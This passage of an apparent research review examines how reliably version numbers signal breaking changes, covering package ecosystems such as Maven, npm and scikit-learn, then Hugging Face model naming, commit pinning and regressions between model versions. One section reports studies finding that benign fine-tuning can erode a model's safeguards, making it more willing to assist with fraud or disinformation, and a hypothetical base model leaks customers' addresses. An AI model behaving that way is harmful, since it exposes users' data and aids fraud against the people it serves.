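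Li and colleagues estimate that breaking changes may affect 33.3% of Go clients. This can't be compared directly with the 7.9% for Java, because it covers only clients of non-major upgrades that the tool had already found to be breaking, while the Java figure covers clients of all upgrades, including harmless ones. Multiplying 33.3% by the 28.6% of non-major upgrades that break gives about 9.5%, which is much closer to the Java figures. This estimate is still crude, because it assumes that breaking upgrades have as many clients as other upgrades.

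Two further differences probably inflate the Go figure. Li and colleagues count every version of a client separately, so a program with fifty releases can appear fifty times. They also count a client as affected if its code uses a type that changed, whether or not the change would stop it from compiling. The most common case, at 45% of affected clients, is a new method in a Go interface (a list of methods that a type must provide). Adding a method breaks a client that supplies its own type to match the list, but not one that only calls the old methods.

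For a Java client, 5.0% for a patch and 7.8% for a minor release are reasonable first estimates of *p*, the probability that a release labelled as compatible breaks the client. If the risks are independent and each is 5.0%, patch releases from 20 libraries would give a client about a 64% chance of at least one break. Recompiling the client would fix some of these breaks.

### Why maintainers choose the wrong number

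Some maintainers don't realise that a change is breaking. Dietrich and colleagues gave 414 Java developers a set of puzzles, each with two versions of a small library and a client compiled against the first. They had to predict whether the client would fail, behave differently or behave the same when it ran with the second version. They were right 51% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Those with more than ten years' experience scored 60%, as did those who rated themselves experts. The overall score rose to 76% on questions where the developer could recompile the client first.

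The 27% that Chen and colleagues report for cases where source and binary compatibility differ needs correcting. In the original paper, it is the score of all respondents, not just experienced ones, on individual puzzles such as one where a method's return type becomes more specific. The 60% also reflects more than binary compatibility, since some of the puzzles depended on behaviour. In one, a method that returned a list of texts is changed to return a list of numbers. The client still links and fails only when it reads an item from the list. Only 20% of respondents got this right. The puzzles were meant to be tricky, though, and a maintainer who is unsure can compile a test client to check.

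However, ignorance of subtle rules can't explain most of the breaking changes in Java and Go. The five most common breaking changes on Maven Central are all removals, and removals account for 60% of the breaking changes in Go. A maintainer doesn't need much experience to know that deleting a method will break the code that calls it. Van Deursen reports more than 86,000 public methods that maintainers removed in minor releases without first marking them as deprecated, the usual warning that a feature will be removed. Presumably many of these maintainers considered the methods internal or believed that nobody used them. The low share of affected clients suggests that they were often right.

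In Rust's popular crates, by contrast, about 40% of the violations that Nowak and colleagues confirmed, counting each kind once per release, occurred because the maintainer had added something. For example, adding an option to a type that lists alternatives breaks any client whose code handles each alternative by name and has no fallback. Changing a private part of a type can also violate SemVer, because it can remove the type's ability to move safely between threads, even if the maintainer never mentioned that ability anywhere. The maintainers of clap, a well-known crate, made a mistake of this sort in version 3.2.0. Nowak and colleagues' own project once stopped compiling because one of its dependencies had violated SemVer.

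Maintainers also make breaking changes deliberately. *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018) reports on 59 breaking changes that the developers of 19 projects confirmed and explained. Most wanted to add features, simplify the interface or make the code easier to maintain. Chen and colleagues attribute more breaking changes to maintenance and design improvements than to new features. In either case the maintainer has a good reason for the change, but someone still has to decide who should do the extra work it creates.

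Software communities differ in how freely they let a new release break existing code. Bogart, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *How to Break an API*, interviewed 28 developers who worked with three collections of packages. Eclipse, a programming environment that other developers extend with plug-ins, has a "prime directive" not to break existing clients. Its developers accept untidy code to avoid doing so, and they have kept one outdated method in place for over 11 years. The goal at CRAN, the main archive for the statistics language R, is for the newest version of every package to work with the newest version of every other. A maintainer whose update would break other packages' tests must first warn those packages' maintainers, who then have a few weeks to adapt or risk having their packages archived. Developers on npm feel freer to break things as long as they signal it in the version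 number, because a client can easily stay on the old version.

A client therefore has different reasons to trust a patch release in each community. An Eclipse client relies mainly on a strong custom of never breaking anything, and a CRAN client relies on other people's tests and emails. An npm client depends most on the version number itself being right. So the Maven rates can't be assumed to hold for npm, or for any community with different habits. Bogart and colleagues chose the three communities for their contrasts, and 28 interviews can't show how common each attitude is. The team later published a larger comparison of ecosystems. Its abstract, which appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *When and How to Make Breaking Changes* (2022), opens with the point that there is no general theory of these differences.

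### Behaviour behind an unchanged interface

All these studies compare interfaces, so a release can pass their checks and still break clients. Bogart and colleagues interviewed an R developer who had rewritten a standard text-processing function. The new version broke code that relied on bugs in the old one, and the developer's tests hadn't caught the problem. If the function's name and arguments stayed the same, comparing interfaces wouldn't have revealed it either.

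The failure to detect behavioural changes matters most for patch releases, because their purpose is to change behaviour. On Maven Central, 14.6% of them broke the interface. The other 85.4% count as compliant only because they kept the interface intact, and the method cannot show how many of those changed a result that some client relied on. Hassnain cites a Java study that found two to four times as many functions with behavioural breaks as with interface breaks. If that ratio holds more widely, the published violation rates miss most of the breaking changes, although not every change of behaviour will cause problems for a client.

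The method also works best in languages such as Java, Go and Rust, where programmers declare function types that a tool can read. JavaScript and Python code often declares much less, so researchers studying npm and Python packages have relied more on running clients' tests against new releases. These tests can also catch changes in behaviour.

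## Client tests and upgrade histories

*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) points out that clients' tests can catch behavioural breaks, which tools that only read code can't reliably detect. Researchers take a client whose tests pass with one version of a package, install a newer version and rerun the tests. If nothing else has changed and a test now fails, the update broke the client.

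Running clients' tests detects only breaks that affect a real client, so it doesn't flag breaks in functions that nobody uses. It also misses any break that the tests don't trigger.

### Broken clients on npm

Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, randomly sampled 384 npm packages that had tests and depended on at least one other package. For each release of these client packages, they restored the code and the direct dependency versions that npm would have chosen at the time. They ran the tests on the 3,230 releases where at least one of those versions had changed since the client's previous release. They deleted any lock files first, so the results show the effects of updates that the version ranges allowed.

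The tests failed for 1,276 releases. The team read the error logs and traced each failure by hand to determine whether a provider was responsible. The clients' own bugs caused 479 failures. Another 261 came from outside resources that no longer existed, such as a discontinued web service, and 86 remained unexplained. The other 450 releases, or 13.9% of those tested, failed because of a change in another package. Of the 384 clients, 45 (11.7%) had at least one such release.

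The 13.9% overstates how often a new break occurs, because one break can affect several of a client's releases in a row. The 450 releases trace back to 64 cases, an average of about seven releases each. A new break therefore occurred in roughly one of every 50 tested releases.

Providers introduced 28 of the 64 breaks (43.75%) in minor releases, 28 in patch releases, five in pre-releases and three in major releases. These are shares of the breaks, so they don't mean that 44% of minor releases break their clients. They also don't show that major releases are safer, because the team set out to study only breaks from minor and patch releases. The three breaks from major releases entered the sample through packages further down the dependency tree.

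Indirect dependencies, which the client hadn't chosen itself, caused 57.8% of the breaks. The method may have raised this share, because the team restored only the direct dependencies to their historical versions. npm chose the indirect ones when the tests ran in 2020, and much newer releases could be available by then.

One client, ember-cli-chartjs, failed in this way. In November 2015 the package ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and the client kept working. In August 2018 another package, broccoli-plugin, began to check its inputs more strictly and rejected that type of object. The client depended on broccoli-plugin indirectly, and npm could no longer install the client, although its own code had not changed. Both changes were bug fixes in patch releases. The failure required both of them, and neither maintainer could easily have foreseen it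 when choosing a version number.

### A changed default in terser

Terser is a program that compresses JavaScript code. Version 4.3.0, a minor release, changed a default so that Terser put an extra pair of brackets around a function passed to another function.

```javascript
// output of terser 4.2.1
foo(function(){});

// output of terser 4.3.0
foo((function(){}));
```

The two lines do the same thing when they run. The client assetgraph-builder had never listed terser as a dependency. It used version 6.0.0 of the package assetgraph, which accepted terser ^4.0.0, so npm installed terser 4.6.10 with the new default. One of the client's tests compared the compressed text with a pattern that did not allow the extra bracket, and the test failed. In version 8.0.0, the client's developers loosened the pattern to match either form.

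The minor number is defensible here because no function had disappeared, the compressed code still worked, and few users would expect its exact text to stay fixed. The client relied on that text anyway, a small case of Hyrum's law. Only a test failed, so people using the client might never have noticed. Venturini and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate providers' mistakes from unusual uses by clients, because packages rarely come with a specification of what they should do.

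Other breaks did more damage. In version 1.4.0 of socket.io, a package for live connections between browsers and servers, the maintainers changed a list of connections into an object that stored each one under its identifier. Code that treated it as a list failed, including karma, a tool for running tests in browsers. Users downloaded karma about 146,000 times in the one day before a fix. Changed features, including defaults, were the most common cause, with 25 of the 64 cases. Changes in the type of an object caused only nine cases but broke 213 of the 450 releases.

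### Crashes and wrong results

Maintainers' own records also indicate how many breaking changes affect the interface and how many affect only behaviour. Maintainers of many npm projects write "BREAKING CHANGE" in the description of any code change that could break a client. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, searched for such descriptions, and for similar notes in changelogs and discussions, in a random sample of 381 popular projects. They kept 1,519 changes for which the maintainers had explained their reasons. Of these, 68.1% changed behaviour without changing how clients call the code, 13.9% were removals and 7.3% were renamings.

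The 68.1% covers only changes that maintainers recognised as breaking. Changes of behaviour may well make up an even larger share of the breaking changes they missed, since a deleted function is hard to overlook. But the share could be lower in Java, because JavaScript code often declares no types. If a JavaScript function stops accepting an empty value, Kong and colleagues may have to count that as a change of behaviour, whereas a language with stricter declarations would show it in the interface.

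Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, isolated behavioural breaks in Java. They took 8,086 clients whose tests all passed and updated 30,548 dependencies, one at a time, to the latest stable version. They excluded updates that stopped the client from compiling and failures caused by linking, and ran each failing set of tests ten times to exclude tests that fail at random. Of the updates, 704 (2.30%) broke at least one test by changing behaviour.

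For each failure, the team then stepped through the intervening releases to find the one that first caused it. The table compares their rates with those that Ochoa and colleagues found for Java clients that used a changed part of an interface.

| Kind of update | Updates tested | Updates with a behavioural break | Behavioural rate | Interface rate (Ochoa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 6,584 | 232 | 3.52% | 11.7% |
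| Minor | 14,856 | 336 | 2.26% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 7,945 | 127 | 1.60% | 5.0% |

In both columns of rates, a patch carries a little under half the risk of a major release. Version numbers therefore give some information about behaviour, even though two-thirds of the behavioural breaks came in minor or patch releases. The behavioural rates are lower, but they include only the breaks that clients' tests caught, so they don't show that behavioural breaks are rarer than interface breaks. Other factors raise the behavioural rates. Ochoa and colleagues looked at the next release of each library, while Jayasuriya and colleagues often skipped many releases, which gave more chances for something to break. And 305 of the 704 harmful updates were to libraries that the client used only for testing, so they couldn't have affected the finished product.

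Jayasuriya and colleagues counted 1,043 test failures after merging duplicates. In 59.35% of them, the program raised an exception, an error that stops the code unless something handles it. The most common runtime exception came from trying to use a missing value. In almost all of the other 40.65%, the code ran but didn't produce the expected result. For example, one client updated guice-servlet, a library for handling web requests, from version 3.0 to 4.0. A request that used to return 200, the code for success, then returned 404, "not found".

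The true share of wrong results is probably higher than 40.65%, because any test that runs the affected code can reveal an exception, but it can reveal a wrong result only if someone has written down the correct result.

### Changed defaults in scikit-learn

Kong and colleagues found 203 changes to what happens when a caller leaves a setting out. These changes are easy to miss because the affected setting doesn't appear in the client's code. In machine learning, they can also change the client's resulting model. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports changed defaults in three Python libraries: 77 in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy.

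Their main example is SVC, the scikit-learn classifier mentioned earlier, whose accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82. By default, SVC measures the similarity of two items at distance *d* as exp(−*γd*²), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The setting *γ* (gamma) controls how quickly it falls. Up to version 0.21, the default was *γ* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of features, such as the different words in a collection of documents. In version 0.22, it became 1/(*nv*), where *v* is the variance of the data.

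Montandon and colleagues ran the same script with both versions to sort about 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Neither version raised an error, but the old default produced a classifier about as useless as guessing, which gives an accuracy of about 0.05 with 20 topics of similar size. The posts contain so many different words that the old default made *γ* very small, and all the posts looked almost identical. The new default also divides by the variance of the data, which is tiny here, and this brought *γ* back to a sensible size.

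Chen and colleagues describe this as accuracy changes of "up to 77 percentage points". In the original paper, that figure comes from one example built to illustrate the problem, not from the largest of many measured effects, and a typical changed default may matter much less. Still, this is the closest case in ordinary software to a provider replacing a model. The client's code and data stay the same, the call succeeds, and the client can notice that the answers come from a different model only by looking at them.

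The version numbers are hard to interpret. All 77 of scikit-learn's changes came in major releases, but the project calls a release major when either of the first two numbers changes. Of those changes, 65 came in versions below 1.0.0, where SemVer allows anything to change. Another 11 came in version 1.1, which under SemVer would be a minor release and should break nothing. Pandas has followed a loose form of SemVer since version 1.0.0, and 6 of its 11 changes came in later minor releases. Its maintainers call the distinction between a bug fix and a breaking change "a judgement call". NumPy made three of its five changes in a bug-fix release, 1.16.3, to close a security hole.

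To see how many users these changes could affect, Montandon and colleagues searched public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. Of 194,099 notebooks that used scikit-learn, 35% left at least one of the affected settings at its default, compared with 21% for pandas and 0.1% for NumPy. Many of these notebooks would still give the same answers as before. Eight of the scikit-learn changes, for example, concern how many jobs run in parallel, which mainly affects speed. Montandon and colleagues class 75% of the 77 as changes of behaviour. They also cite a study in which fewer than 14% of public notebooks listed the packages they needed. Someone who reruns a notebook without such a list may get a different default without knowing it.

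Scikit-learn's maintainers handle part of this problem in their release notes. Under the heading "Changed models", scikit-learn's *Version 1.2.2* lists models that may come out differently in version 1.2.1, a bug-fix release, even when trained with the same data and settings. The notes for version 1.3.0 have a similar list, which includes a new way of breaking ties that can alter predicted labels. A user can check such a list for the one model they depend on, which is far more useful than knowing that the second number in the version went up, though the list can only include changes the maintainers noticed.

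### How much a passing build shows

Many clients have no tests to run. Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 43.25% of the 17,611 Java clients they started with had none. On npm, Venturini and colleagues found a usable test command in only about half of the packages that depend on others. Both teams had to exclude these clients, so their break rates describe the better-tested part of each community. Developers of the excluded clients would learn of a behavioural break only when something went wrong in use.

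Where tests exist, they often don't reach the code that an update changes. According to Chen and colleagues, Hejderup and Gousios found that tests in Java projects covered 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 21% of the calls to transitive ones (the dependencies of dependencies). Hejderup and Gousios also planted faults in the dependencies, and the tests caught 47% of those in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. The 47% is lower than the 58% presumably because a test can run code without checking its result.

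A catch rate of 47% makes a passing build fairly weak evidence that an update is safe. If 5% of updates break a client, then 50 out of 1,000 do, and the tests catch about 23 of them. Of the 977 updates that pass, 27 are broken, or 2.8%, so passing the tests cuts the risk by a little less than half. With a catch rate of 35%, the remaining risk would be 3.3%.

Other studies give much higher catch rates. Chen and colleagues report that client tests caught 89% of planted behavioural breaks in the evaluation of a newer tool, Gilesi. Kong and colleagues found that 81% of the documented breaking changes they tested on npm made a test fail. Chen and colleagues attribute those changes to clients, but in the original paper both the changes and the tests are the providers'. A maintainer writes tests for a whole package and usually knows which part has just changed, so a client shouldn't expect its own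 tests to catch 81%.

Even the maintainers' tests missed the remaining 19%. In one case, the maintainers of octokit/rest.js, a package for communicating with GitHub, removed an option for following redirects. The removal matters only when a server replies that a page has moved, and no test covered that situation. A client's tests can easily have the same gap, because developers tend not to simulate rare conditions.

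Clients of the same library can use each other's tests to check more of its code. In *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025) found that adding the test suites of five other clients to one client's own tests almost doubled the share of a library's code that was tested. But those suites check what the other clients need from the library, so they could all pass even if an update breaks something that only the first client uses.

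### Recovery and delay

A client that receives a bad update usually has to wait for somebody else to repair it. In the npm study, providers fixed 32 of the 64 breaks (50%), and the affected clients recovered by themselves in 13 (20.3%). In another 12 (18.8%), the repair came from a package between the client and the source of the break. The body of the paper counts both of these last two groups as recovery by clients, for a total of 39.1%. Nobody had repaired the remaining seven. The abstract says that clients recovered by themselves in half of the cases, which the detailed results don't support.

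Providers took a median of seven days to publish a fix. Clients that recovered without a fix, or before it arrived, took a median of 134 days. Changelogs mentioned the change at the time in only 23 of the 64 cases, so many of these clients first had to work out which package was responsible.

Venturini and colleagues found that 38.5% of clients that had accepted new releases through a caret range went back to an older version and pinned it exactly after an update broke them. But in about 60% of cases, the affected packages kept the same type of range and only moved it to a different version. Developers don't usually give up automatic updates after one bad release, perhaps because pinning would mean more work.

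Other clients avoid the risk by not updating. Chen and colleagues report, in a single table entry, that client projects in one study ignored 69% of new releases and upgraded to 60% of the available ones. These figures conflict unless they measure different things, so the exact share of releases that clients skip is uncertain.

Waiting makes the eventual update more likely to fail. Chen and colleagues report that in an earlier Java study by Jayasuriya and colleagues, 11.58% of updates straight to the latest version broke the client, compared with 4.35% of updates to the next version. Frequent updates may still cause more breaks in total. If each step carries an independent risk of 4.35%, the chance that at least one of three steps fails is 12.5%, which is higher than the risk of a single update to the latest version. A client that waits can also skip releases that were broken only briefly.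 But when the larger update fails, its developers have many more changes to search through for the cause.

The stronger argument against waiting is security. Vikram and colleagues call a pin "stale" if a client published a release with an old version of a library when a newer one with the same major number was already available. In a May 2023 snapshot of Maven, more than 60% of the clients of the 500 most popular libraries had at least one stale pin. A pin counts as stale even if the newer version came out only a day earlier, but some of the pinned versions were more than a year out of date.

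Using an older snapshot gave people time to discover vulnerabilities in the releases of that period. Of the possible updates, 10% would have reduced the number of known vulnerabilities and 3% would have introduced new ones. More than 22,000 clients could have removed vulnerabilities by updating, and most of those vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. These counts don't show whether a client used the vulnerable part of a library, so fewer clients may have been at risk.

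Unreliable version numbers explain only some of this delay. On Maven, developers name an exact version of a dependency by default, so a pin becomes outdated if they do nothing. Vikram and colleagues suggest that Maven has this default because its packages have often broken SemVer's rules. Delay can do serious harm whatever its cause. In 2017, attackers stole the data of more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in the Java library Apache Struts. Equifax hadn't installed a fixed version that had been available for over two months.

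## Version names of open and fine-tuned models

A client of an open model, like a client of a package, downloads its files and can keep them. Many providers publish open models on the website Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. Unlike npm and Maven Central, Hugging Face doesn't require a version number for every release. Providers who number a model usually put the number in the repository's name, as in "mxbai-rerank-large-v1", and nobody checks the number.

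### How providers name their models

For *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) collected 196,211 language models in March 2024. They kept the 53,027 whose base model (the model each was built from) they could identify, then dropped 800 of unknown size. The remaining 52,227 are about a quarter of the original collection and are probably better labelled than the rest.

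Two of the researchers examined a sample of 384 names, each from a different owner. They split the names into parts and sorted the parts into 12 kinds, such as base model, size, task and version. The kinds occurred in 148 combinations. The most common combination was an invented name by itself, such as "ScandiBERT", but it made up only 18% of the sample. The full set of names probably contains more than 148 combinations, since a sample of 384 produced that many.

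A script then searched all 52,227 names for a "v" followed by a number and found 3,471 that matched, or 6.64%. The search misses names such as "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1", which has no "v" directly before the version number. It also counts version numbers that belong to another model. In "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-4-bit", for example, v0.2 is the version of the Mistral model that someone compressed. An owner who never updates a model has little need for a version number, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault.

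The abstract reports that names and documentation did not reflect 40.87% of changes to weight files. In the body of the paper, 40.87% is the share of all file changes that affected weight files (524,419 of 1,282,874). The paper also states that names reflected only 0.66% of the weight-file changes, but this is the number of versioned names (3,471) divided by the number of weight-file changes (524,419). Neither figure measures how many new versions went unannounced. Owners often split a large model's weights across several files, so one update can count many times. The figures do show that owners can replace a repository's weights and keep its name, so the name doesn't identify a fixed set of weights.

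Names are no better a guide to ancestry. The study traces all 52,227 models to 299 base models, and the 15 most common account for 85.8% of the set. However, the researchers took most of the base names from a configuration field that gives the architecture type, so the 299 are closer to families than to particular models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot. The file gives the model's type as "gpt2", but another field lists Microsoft's DialoGPT-small as its immediate parent. The first study would count rockchatbot under GPT-2, which leaves out the training that produced DialoGPT.

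### Major and minor labels

Ajibode and colleagues classified whole numbers such as v2 as major versions and decimals such as v1.2 as minor versions. They sampled 330 major and 288 minor versions and searched each owner's repositories for an earlier or later version of the same model. They found none for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones, which left 141 major pairs and about 100 minor pairs to compare.

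| What differed within the pair | Major pairs | Minor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% |
| Size of the weight file | 67% | 48% |
| Model card (the model's documentation page) | 71% | 80% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, so the labels carry some information. But file size is a poor test of whether the weights have changed. Retraining can change every weight without changing the file size, because the number of weights and their precision stay the same. Some pairs with equal file sizes may therefore behave quite differently.

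The researchers next read the documentation for 71 major and 40 minor pairs whose weight files differed in size, and sorted the changes they found into nine categories. The paper's introduction gives an average of 31 changes for major versions and 10 for minor versions. The results section gives 28 and 8. Its list of changes shows that these are the numbers of different *types* of change found across all the pairs. The percentages in that list imply about 157 documented changes in total, or fewer than two per pair, so 31 can't be the average for one release. The gap between 28 and 8 may be partly due to the larger number of major pairs, which gave more chances to find a rare type.

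In the paper's results, three of the nine categories of change differed significantly between major and minor versions: configuration, licence and a mixed category that includes tags and languages. The introduction, however, says that the categories did not differ significantly. Some of the other six results are puzzling. For example, the paper lists architecture changes only for major versions, yet its test for that category shows no sign of a difference (*p* = 1.00). In samples this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two groups are alike.

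The evidence supports the claim that a user can't reliably tell from a version label what kind of change to expect. It doesn't go as far as the abstract's conclusion that providers often choose major and minor numbers "arbitrarily". Most of these providers never claimed to follow SemVer, and "major" and "minor" are the researchers' terms. A provider might number models by training run, which would be consistent but wouldn't help users judge compatibility. The researchers also didn't run the models, so the study can't show whether a move from v1 to v2 breaks more clients than a move from v1.1 to v1.2. The documentation doesn't always explain what changed either. When Superswallow-70b went from v0.2 to v0.3, its weight file changed size, but the only change in its documentation was the model's name.

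### What a commit hash fixes

Hugging Face repositories use Git, which saves each set of changes as a "commit" and gives it a hash computed from the files and their history. For a very large file, the repository holds a short pointer that contains the file's own hash, so the commit hash covers the weights as well. Code that downloads a model can request a particular commit by its hash.

```python
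AutoModel.from_pretrained("example/base-7b")

AutoModel.from_pretrained("example/base-7b", revision="v1.0.0")

AutoModel.from_pretrained("example/base-7b",
    revision="7b1d0c4e9a52f38d6e0b91c7a4f5238e6d1097bc")
```

The first call fetches whatever the owner has published most recently. The second fetches the files tagged "v1.0.0", which looks like an exact pin even though the owner, or an attacker who has taken over the account, can move the tag to different files. Git allows this, although SemVer forbids changing a released version. Only the third call fixes the files, so Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a program that checks Python code for security problems, treats the first two as unsafe. A client that didn't choose a commit can still find out which one it received. The download library described in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* records the hash behind each name and stores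 each commit's files in a separate folder.

Few projects pin their models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for their main functions. Only 47 of them (12%) specified a model version anywhere. Even that figure overstates how many had fixed the files, because the researchers accepted tags, which can be moved, as well as commits.

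A deployer who pins a commit can still get different answers from the same weights, because the commit doesn't fix the serving software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also lists hardware among the causes. Some repositories include sampling settings such as the temperature, which a commit does fix. But the 2026 configuration study by Ajibode and colleagues found that derived models often drop these settings, which leaves the choice to the serving software or the deployer.

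A commit hash also can't show whether two versions are compatible. It changes completely whether the owner corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation or replaces all the weights. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) reports that documentation made up 53.6% of changes to recent models on the site. Many new hashes therefore probably don't reflect any change in a model's answers. But some documentation edits change prompt templates, which show users how to lay out the text they send, and a user who adopts a new template may get different replies from the same weights.

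A hash also does not keep the files available. In the 2024 study, 95 of the 52,227 repositories became inaccessible while the researchers were working. Michaelov and colleagues recommend storing a copy of the model where possible. A deployer that rents a hosted copy of an open model has no files to hash, and the host may change that copy without notice.

### When the base model changes

Suppose a company publishes an open model as "example/base-7b". In March, a shop fine-tunes it on past customer conversations and publishes the result as "shop/returns-v1". A volunteer then makes a smaller, quantised copy called "volunteer/returns-v1-4bit". In May, the company finds that its base model tends to reveal customers' addresses, retrains it and puts the new weights in the same repository. The table uses shortened, invented hashes.

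| Identifier | March | After the May revision |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's name | example/base-7b | unchanged |
| Base model's latest commit | 3a9f | c07e |
| Fine-tuned model's name | shop/returns-v1 | unchanged |
| Fine-tuned model's latest commit | 81d2 | unchanged |
| Base model listed on the shop's model card | example/base-7b | unchanged |
| Quantised copy's name | volunteer/returns-v1-4bit | unchanged |
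| Quantised copy's latest commit | f56b | unchanged |

Only the base model's commit hash changes. The examples in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* fill the base model field with a repository name and no commit. Someone who finds the shop's model in June can see that it came from example/base-7b, but not which version of the weights it used. The dates help here because the shop published its model before the revision. They would not be enough for a model published in late May, since its owner might have trained it from an older download.

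What happens to the shop's model depends on how the shop published it. If the repository contains a complete set of weights, the model behaves exactly as before. The fine-tuning may have stopped it from revealing addresses, but its user would have to test it to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of open models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, whereas the host of a closed model can apply a fix for everyone.

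The shop may instead have published an adapter, an add-on file that some fine-tuning methods produce. The client's software then downloads the base model separately. Unless the base model is pinned to a specific commit, a fresh installation in June will combine the March adapter with the May weights. If the new weights have the same layout, they will load without an error, even if nobody has tested the combination. The assistant can then behave differently even though the shop has changed none of its own identifiers. In npm, a lock file prevents the equivalent problem by recording indirect dependencies.

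The company could have avoided this by publishing the revised weights as "example/base-7b-v2". Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends separate repositories for different weights and a link from the old model's page to the new one. Adding the link gives the old repository a new commit hash even though its weights haven't changed. The link appears as a banner on the old base model's page, so people who look only at the shop's page won't see it.

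Quantised copies go through another step, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 at 4 bits, apart from some overhead. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software has to round. If the available values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.18 and 0.23 both become 0.2. The rounding errors slightly alter the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a different one may be selected, which can change the rest of the reply.

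The volunteer's "v1" therefore identifies the shop's model as the source, but doesn't mean that the copy gives the same answers. "4bit" doesn't identify one set of weights, because quantisation methods round differently. If the shop later corrects returns-v1, the volunteer's copy will keep the old fault until someone makes a new copy from the corrected model. Hugging Face lets owners mark a copy as "quantized" and name its source, and its checklist advises them to document differences in performance.

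In the 2024 study, 70.72% of models had nothing in their name, tags or configuration to show how they were made. Of the 15,287 that did, 69.3% were quantised and 29.6% fine-tuned. The quantised share is probably inflated, because the researchers counted models stored as 16-bit numbers, an ordinary format, as quantised.

### Changes outside the trained task

If the shop fine-tunes the revised base model, it has to choose between names such as v1.1 and v2. Ajibode and colleagues (2024) suggest that a new base model should usually mean a major version and fine-tuning on new data a minor one. Users could then learn something from the version number about how the provider made the model. But SemVer's major number depends on how a change affects clients, and fine-tuning can have effects far from the task it was meant to improve.

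*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their source models on several kinds of risky behaviour. The training tasks weren't necessarily harmful, but in many categories the fine-tuned models became riskier on average. For versions of Qwen3-14B, the increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyber misuse and fraud. On copyright, versions of both Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B became safer on average. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't make models less safe in every category, and the paper concludes that each fine-tuned model needs separate tests for each category.

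*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that even harmless, general-purpose training data can partly remove a model's safeguards. Among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken the safeguards most. The shop's staff would have little reason to suspect that the layout of their refund instructions could affect the model's safety. If they tested the new model only on questions about returns, it could score better than the old one and still have become more willing to help with fraud.

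These experiments make it hard to defend a rule that fine-tuning on new data is always a minor change. However, they measure changes in behaviour under test prompts, so they don't show what share of fine-tuned releases would break a real client.

### Whether practice has improved

The 2024 study criticized Hugging Face for having no dedicated fields for version information. Model owners can now use one field to link a model to its successor and another to state how it relates to its base model, but neither shows whether the new version is compatible.

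Many owners leave the available fields empty. In June 2026, Ajibode and colleagues reported that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were missing across 317,133 language models. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. With its predictions included, the number of traceable chains from parent to child rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 56.6%. Predicted labels can be wrong, and even a correct fine-tuning label does not identify the commit that the fine-tuning started from.

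For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Compulsory semantic versioning was among the publishers' three most popular proposals, while users cared more about complete model cards and disclosure of dependencies. Fewer than one in ten invitees took part, so the percentages are rough.

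Neither 2026 study repeats the count of version numbers in names, so it isn't known whether the 6.64% has risen. The survey suggests that versions are still scattered across repositories. In it, 42% of publishers expected resistance to a rule that would put all versions of a model in one repository, and one publisher described separate repositories for each version as "standard practice".

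## Experiments that compare successive models on the same tasks

Names, tags and file hashes don't show how differently two models behave, so researchers send the same prompts to an older and a newer model, score every answer and compare the scores case by case. This is much like rerunning a client's tests after a package update, except that researchers expect some failures. The newer model nearly always gets a few questions wrong that the older one got right, so researchers need to know how many and which ones.

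### Counting negative flips

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 test cases correctly. Its replacement answers 850 correctly but gets 60 of the original 800 wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 60 cases are negative flips. The new model also corrects 110 old mistakes, so accuracy rises by 50 cases, or 5 percentage points. A provider could truthfully announce that improvement, but a client that sends only the kinds of question the old model answered correctly would lose 7.5% of its correct answers and gain no new ones.

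Accuracy figures put only loose limits on the number of negative flips, which are tasks the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. If the older model solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the newer one solves 850, there could be anywhere from 0 to 150 negative flips. There would be about 120 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right:

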